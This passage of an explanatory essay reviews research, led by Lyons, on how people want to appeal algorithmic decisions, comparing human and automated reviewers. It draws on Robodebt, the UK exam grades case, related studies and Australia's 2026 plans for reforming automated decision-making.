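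The wish for an affordable review also conflicts with the rest of the list. If the university rejects 10,000 applicants, one in twenty appeals, and each fresh human review takes two hours, the reviews will take 1,000 hours, not counting time spent communicating with applicants. If the fee is low, the university has to pay for most of this work. It might respond by hurrying its reviewers or restricting who can appeal. Low cost still matters, since a review is of no use to a rejected student who cannot afford it, but the preference for it does not settle who should pay.

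The study also covered eight perspectives on the review, and perspective made little difference. This is encouraging for designers, because a university would struggle to build one process for groups that wanted opposite things. People involved in a real appeal may still disagree, because they have interests that a person doesn't gain by taking a perspective in a study, such as a department's budget or a place at the university. Wang and colleagues note earlier research in which people targeted by a decision reacted differently from people who observed it.

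A study can fail to detect a difference because there is none large enough to matter, or because its estimates are too imprecise. In their own experiment, Wang and colleagues decided beforehand that the smallest difference that would matter was five percentage points. They then tested whether the plausible range of their estimate stayed within that limit, which gives a firmer basis for saying that something makes little difference.

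Taken with the 2022 results, the study shows that people preferred human reviewers in both lending and university admissions. The other features overlapped only in part. Speed was included only in 2022 and cost only in 2025, so a university cannot learn from comparing the two studies whether its applicants would rather wait longer or pay more.

### From imagined choices to real appeals

People who choose a review process in a study do not have to go through it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own hiring experiment, where respondents compared hypothetical systems and could not reject both. The researchers told respondents whether features such as an appeal were available, but not how well they worked, and presented them as costing the applicant nothing.

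Lyons improved on that last point in 2025 by including cost, but participants only imagined paying the fee. Someone who has just lost a loan or a university place also has to read the notice, find the evidence, meet a deadline and perhaps explain something painful to a stranger. They may sincerely prefer direct communication with a human reviewer when they answer a questionnaire, but fill in a short online form when they have to appeal. They may also do nothing, as many of the social media users in Sarah Myers West's survey did. Asking people to choose between two kinds of review therefore reveals little about how many would use either.

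We also can't tell from these preferences which kind of review would correct the most mistakes, because an imagined case usually contains no hidden error for the reviewer to find or miss. Other experiments give reason not to assume that the review people prefer is the most accurate. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026, *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*) found that adding a human with final authority could make an algorithmic process seem as fair as a human one, even when the human's scrutiny was minimal. Sele and Chugunova (2022, *Putting a Human in the Loop*) found that keeping a human involved made people more willing to accept algorithmic recommendations but made the decisions less accurate.

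An organisation could therefore follow Lyons's results closely and still run a poor review. Its reviewers might be human, polite and easy to reach, yet overlook proof that a debt was repaid. To test for this, the organisation could give them old cases, some of which it knew had been decided wrongly, and count how many wrong decisions they corrected and how many sound ones they reversed. It could then compare those figures with the results of a faster or partly automated review of the same cases.

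## How her conclusions compare with real appeals and other studies

Before she ran her experiments, Lyons argued that even a good review process should not be people's main protection against bad algorithmic decisions. Two failed government systems, one British and one Australian, offer a test of that argument. Other researchers have since studied whom people want to make a decision, whom they want to review it, and what stops them from appealing.

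### Appeals as the last line of defence

In discussing the public submissions, Lyons and colleagues concluded that people need a way to contest decisions, but that it should be "the last line of defence". A decision is reviewed on appeal only if the affected person acts, and some people have much less time, money or knowledge than others. Lyons and her co-authors therefore wanted organisations to design a system lawfully from the start and to consult the people it would affect. Independent oversight, audits and monitoring would follow, and appeals would deal with the remaining mistakes.

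They also worried that organisations would treat appeals as a substitute for this work. The AI Now Institute had reported that some American governments cited their appeals processes "to resist oversight and reform", arguing that appeals would correct any errors.

The three researchers made a similar case to general readers in Pursuit (2021). They doubted that procedures built to catch human bias and error would suit algorithms, and thought human review might be too much work for any team. If people could check and correct the information a system held about them, fewer would need a formal appeal.

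None of this makes appeals unnecessary. Lyons and her co-authors also described contesting a decision as a way to exercise autonomy, "a right rather than a protection". On that view, people should be able to challenge important decisions even if audits have made mistakes rare.

### The British exam grades

In 2020, pandemic restrictions prevented British students from sitting exams in person, so the regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to determine their final-year grades. Students protested, and critics feared that the algorithm discriminated by social background. The authorities scrapped its grades and used teachers' assessments instead. According to the article in Pursuit, one of the main criticisms was that students had no appeal process.

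An appeal could have helped a student whose grade rested on a data error, but it would have done less for one who thought the method itself was unfair to students from poorer backgrounds. Lyons and her co-authors raise this problem in the article when they ask on what grounds someone can contest a decision if the algorithm worked as programmed.

The protests got rid of the method for all students, including those who would never have appealed. This supports the argument for examining a system's design before using it. But if students had no way to appeal, the case can't show how well appeals would have worked. Robodebt is the better test because people did appeal, and some won.

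### Robodebt

Robodebt is the popular name for an automated system that the Australian Government used for four years to claim money back from welfare recipients. The system compared records of their welfare payments with their tax returns and raised a "debt" when the two seemed not to match. The law required the government to prove that a person owed the money, but in its letters the government pressed recipients to prove that they did not.

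Recipients could ask Australia's administrative appeals tribunal to review a debt. Lyons and colleagues recount that the tribunal overturned some debts because of problems with the system as a whole, yet the government kept using the system. The government conceded that the system was unlawful and agreed to refund the payments only after a class action began. By then, the system had put financial pressure on thousands of vulnerable people, many of whom never contested their notices.

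A hypothetical example shows why successful appeals were not enough. If an agency sends 10,000 unlawful debt notices and 500 people appeal and win, the agency can cancel those 500 debts and continue as before. However good the 500 reviews are, the other 9,500 people still face debts they do not owe.

The tribunal also offered much of what participants in Lyons's later experiments wanted. Its reviewers were human, independent of the agency, and able to decide a case afresh. A review process can therefore suit people's preferences and still leave a faulty system in place.

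The case supports the "last line of defence" argument, although the class action was itself a way of contesting the decisions, and it succeeded where individual appeals had not. The government might have stopped sooner if the law had required it to re-examine the whole scheme once the tribunal had overturned several debts for the same reason.

A lawyer could also have spotted the reversed burden of proof before the first letter went out, because it was part of the scheme's design. But a department that wants a scheme to go ahead may not welcome legal advice against it, so the oversight Lyons and her co-authors recommended would have to be independent.

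### Why many people do not appeal

Research on housing assistance helps explain why people may not contest a decision even when they have the right to. Harvard CRCS's *Contestability on the Margins* summarises a 2024 study in which researchers interviewed 44 people in the urban north-east of the United States and rural South India. The interviewees were applicants, staff who ran the services, and intermediaries such as lawyers, social workers and charity workers. The researchers chose decisions made without algorithms to learn how people already dealt with refusals.

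Applicants needed an explanation of the refusal, but it was not enough. Some were afraid to object, and others lacked the legal knowledge to use the explanation. Human review was not enough either, because applicants could not always speak in a way that officials found convincing. In India, where the difference in power was especially large, officials might ignore them.

The intermediaries made contesting possible by making applicants feel safer about objecting, helping them build an effective appeal, and pressing officials to respond. Many American applicants did not know whom to call for this help. It was easier to find in rural India because charity workers went door to door.

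The housing applicants in these interviews found officials hard to influence, which complicates Lyons's 2023 explanation that people prefer human reviewers because humans seem easier to influence. Both findings could be right, since someone who imagines an appeal may be more confident of persuading an official than someone who has tried. Lyons's 2025 study did not include help with the appeal among its five features, so participants could not say how much they would give up for an adviser.

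The housing study is closer to Lyons's work on prevention. Some American applicants had the right to explain their circumstances before officials could refuse them over a criminal record, which resembles the fair hearing in her 2019 list. The researchers suggested that an algorithm could likewise request more information in borderline cases.

### Who decides first and who reviews

A large American survey seems at first to contradict Lyons's finding that people prefer human reviewers. The law professors Derek Bambauer and Michael Risch describe it in *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers?*, published by Brookings. About 4,000 people each considered one of four decisions: a coffee-shop gift card, a bank loan, a place in a clinical trial or a traffic fine. The researchers randomly assigned each person a human or an algorithm to make the decision, gave details such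 as the cost, speed and accuracy of both, and asked whether the person wanted to switch. Overall, 52.2% chose the algorithm.

| Condition or scenario | Share choosing the algorithm |
|---|---|
| Algorithm had the better price or benefit | 61% |
| Price or benefit was equal | 43% |
| Algorithm was faster | 57% |
| Speed was equal | 48% |
| No information about accuracy | 35% |
| Bank loan | 58.4% |
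| Gift card | 56.4% |
| Traffic fine | 44% |

Bambauer and Risch asked who should make the initial decision, while Lyons asked who should review a decision that had gone against someone. A loan applicant may want a fast, cheap answer from an algorithm and still want a person to review her case if she is refused. She may even accept the algorithm more readily because she expects to be able to appeal to a person.

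In the survey, 65% of respondents chose the human when they knew nothing about accuracy, but they split almost evenly when the human and the algorithm were equally accurate. Lyons's 2022 and 2025 experiments did not include accuracy as a feature, so some of her participants may have preferred a human reviewer because they assumed a human would make fewer mistakes. Adding each reviewer's error rate to the choices would show how much of the preference depends on that assumption.

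In both Lyons's research and Bambauer and Risch's survey, people cared about cost and speed. Bambauer and Risch found that price affected people's choices more than either speed or accuracy. Only 26% chose an error-prone algorithm over a human of unknown accuracy at the same price, but 42% did so when the algorithm was meaningfully cheaper.

Interviews provide more direct evidence that people can accept an algorithm as the first decision-maker but not as the reviewer. For *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (2025), Yurrita, Verma and colleagues interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes to visitors. They based the scenario on a system Amsterdam had designed, but not yet used, to help officials decide which reports of illegal holiday rentals to investigate. Each participant read a mock letter saying that their home was an illegal rental.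 The letter was only a first warning but mentioned a possible penalty of up to €21,750.

The participants generally did not object to the city using an algorithm at the first stage, but they insisted on a human reviewer. They thought an AI reviewer would be unable to change the result, and a person could handle unclear cases. They also wanted the reviewer to listen and show empathy. The first reason fits Lyons's theory about control, while the wish for empathy fits the older idea that a hearing shows respect.

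Like the housing applicants, many of them wanted help from a third party. They thought a person could dispute her own case alone, but that challenging the system would take a group. They also agreed that correcting the AI's mistakes was not their responsibility, and a few wanted compensation for the time an appeal would take. These views are very close to Lyons's concern about the burden on individuals.

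The interviews also support a warning in her 2021 paper that the basic technical explanations then available would limit what people could contest. Participants saw a list of features, each with a number showing how much it had raised the risk score, such as 3.87 for the street code. One participant complained that he could not tell from the list whether he had broken a rule or only had some probability of having done so, and he wanted to know what he had done wrong.

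Yurrita and colleagues cite Lyons's 2021 paper several times and use its list of policy questions, including who can contest a decision and what kind of review they should get. They also criticise the paper's framework as lacking empirical grounding. That is too strong, because Lyons had analysed 65 submissions. However, few of these came from individuals, and she had not interviewed people about decisions that might affect them. The interviews by Yurrita's team fill part of this gap, though their sample was small and every participant had a university degree.

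### What the human does

In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025), the same team used an experiment with 223 participants to test how people judge a decision-maker. In half of the scenarios, an AI system identified an illegal rental and triggered the warning letter. In the rest, the system only advised an official, who made the decision. The researchers also varied the type of model and the source of its data.

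Participants rated the official with AI advice as more able and more benevolent than the AI alone. The type of decision-maker explained about a third of the variation in rated ability, which is a large effect. On a scale from −3 to 3, the average benevolence rating was −0.49 with the official and −1.68 without, so adding a person made the process seem less uncaring but still not kind. Further analysis suggested that people saw the process with an official as fairer because they thought the decision-maker had more ability and integrity.

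Some earlier studies found no clear difference in fairness between automated decisions and decisions with human involvement. The researchers suggest this may be because the humans in those studies mostly supervised the system, whereas their official made the final decision. They also measured people's views of the decision-maker before asking about fairness, which could explain some of the difference.

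This experiment suggests that people care about what the human actually does, which fits Lyons's 2025 finding that people wanted the reviewer to make a fresh decision. But the experiment concerns the first decision, so it neither confirms nor contradicts her findings on review.

### Preferring an appeal and being satisfied by it

Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues (2020) reported a result that is harder to reconcile with Lyons's early work. In an online experiment on social media moderation, they compared people given different ways to appeal an unfavourable decision with people given no appeal. None of the appeal designs improved how fair, accountable or trustworthy the decision seemed, or how much control people felt they had.

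In her experiments, Lyons asked people which of two reviews they would choose. Someone can prefer a human reviewer to an algorithm and still think the original decision was unfair, so her preference results don't conflict with Vaccaro's. But Vaccaro's experiment is evidence against Lyons's 2020 claim that offering a legitimate way to contest a decision makes people see the procedure as fairer, at least for content moderation.

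The appeals suggest one reason for the result. Besides disputing the decision, people objected to the aim of moderating content and to the use of automation. A reviewer who can only restore a post cannot answer those objections. Students who thought the exam algorithm unfair would have had the same problem with an appeal limited to their own grades.

### Reviewers built on language models

An algorithmic reviewer can now do more than run the same calculation again. A large language model can discuss a case with an appellant, ask questions and respond to new evidence. Lyons published her first experiment in 2022, before chatbots of this kind were in wide use, and Yurrita and colleagues held their interviews in July and August 2023. The people they interviewed valued human reviewers partly because humans could go beyond frequently asked questions, but this is a much weaker reason to prefer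 humans over current models. An AI reviewer can change the result only if its operator gives it the authority to do so.

How far Lyons's findings apply to a language model that reviews appeals depends on why people want a human reviewer. A good language model might satisfy people who mainly want someone to understand their case, but it would not satisfy those who want a person to take responsibility for the answer. An experiment could separate these reasons by offering people a human reviewer, a language model that discusses the case, and an algorithm that only recalculates the result, all equally accurate and fast.

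Boughey (2026), in *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, writes that language models have drastically increased the workload of many courts, tribunals and complaints bodies. A model could help a housing applicant without a lawyer write an appeal, but if thousands of people do the same, they may all wait longer for a human reviewer. Lyons raised doubts in 2021 about whether human review could keep up, and the added workload makes those doubts more pressing.

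### Australia's plans in 2026

The royal commission into robodebt recommended that Australia consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions in government services. Brookes reports in *Govt urged to act on automated decision-making reform* that the government agreed in 2023 to consider one and accepted that it must offer clear paths to review.

A public consultation followed between November 2024 and January 2025. The summary in *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (Attorney-General's Department, 2025) reports that people should learn how to seek internal and external review, and that a human should be able to review or replace a wrong decision. These points resemble Lyons's conclusions, but the summary does not cite her work, and lawyers and advocates had long made similar arguments.

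The consultation included a survey with only 20 respondents. Eighteen said it was very important that people could ask for a review, and 17 said the same about having a human who could fix an error. The survey asked about each safeguard separately, so unlike Lyons's choice experiments, it cannot show which safeguards people would give up to get others.

The government had planned ten mandatory safeguards for high-risk AI, including the ability to challenge automated decisions, but has since abandoned them, according to New Kerala. It still plans to introduce the framework for federal agencies that it announced in July 2026. The Attorney-General's Department says the aim is fair, accurate and transparent decision-making, in a short description that does not mention review.

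In September, The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* reported that the government had still not committed to introducing safeguards. This is compatible with the July announcement, which promised to develop a framework without saying which safeguards it would contain.

Kate Chaney's bill, which includes a right to review, is more specific. It would require human oversight of high-risk decisions whether or not anyone appealed, putting oversight ahead of appeals as Lyons and her co-authors recommended. OPAX lists the bill as still before parliament, with no stage recorded since September.
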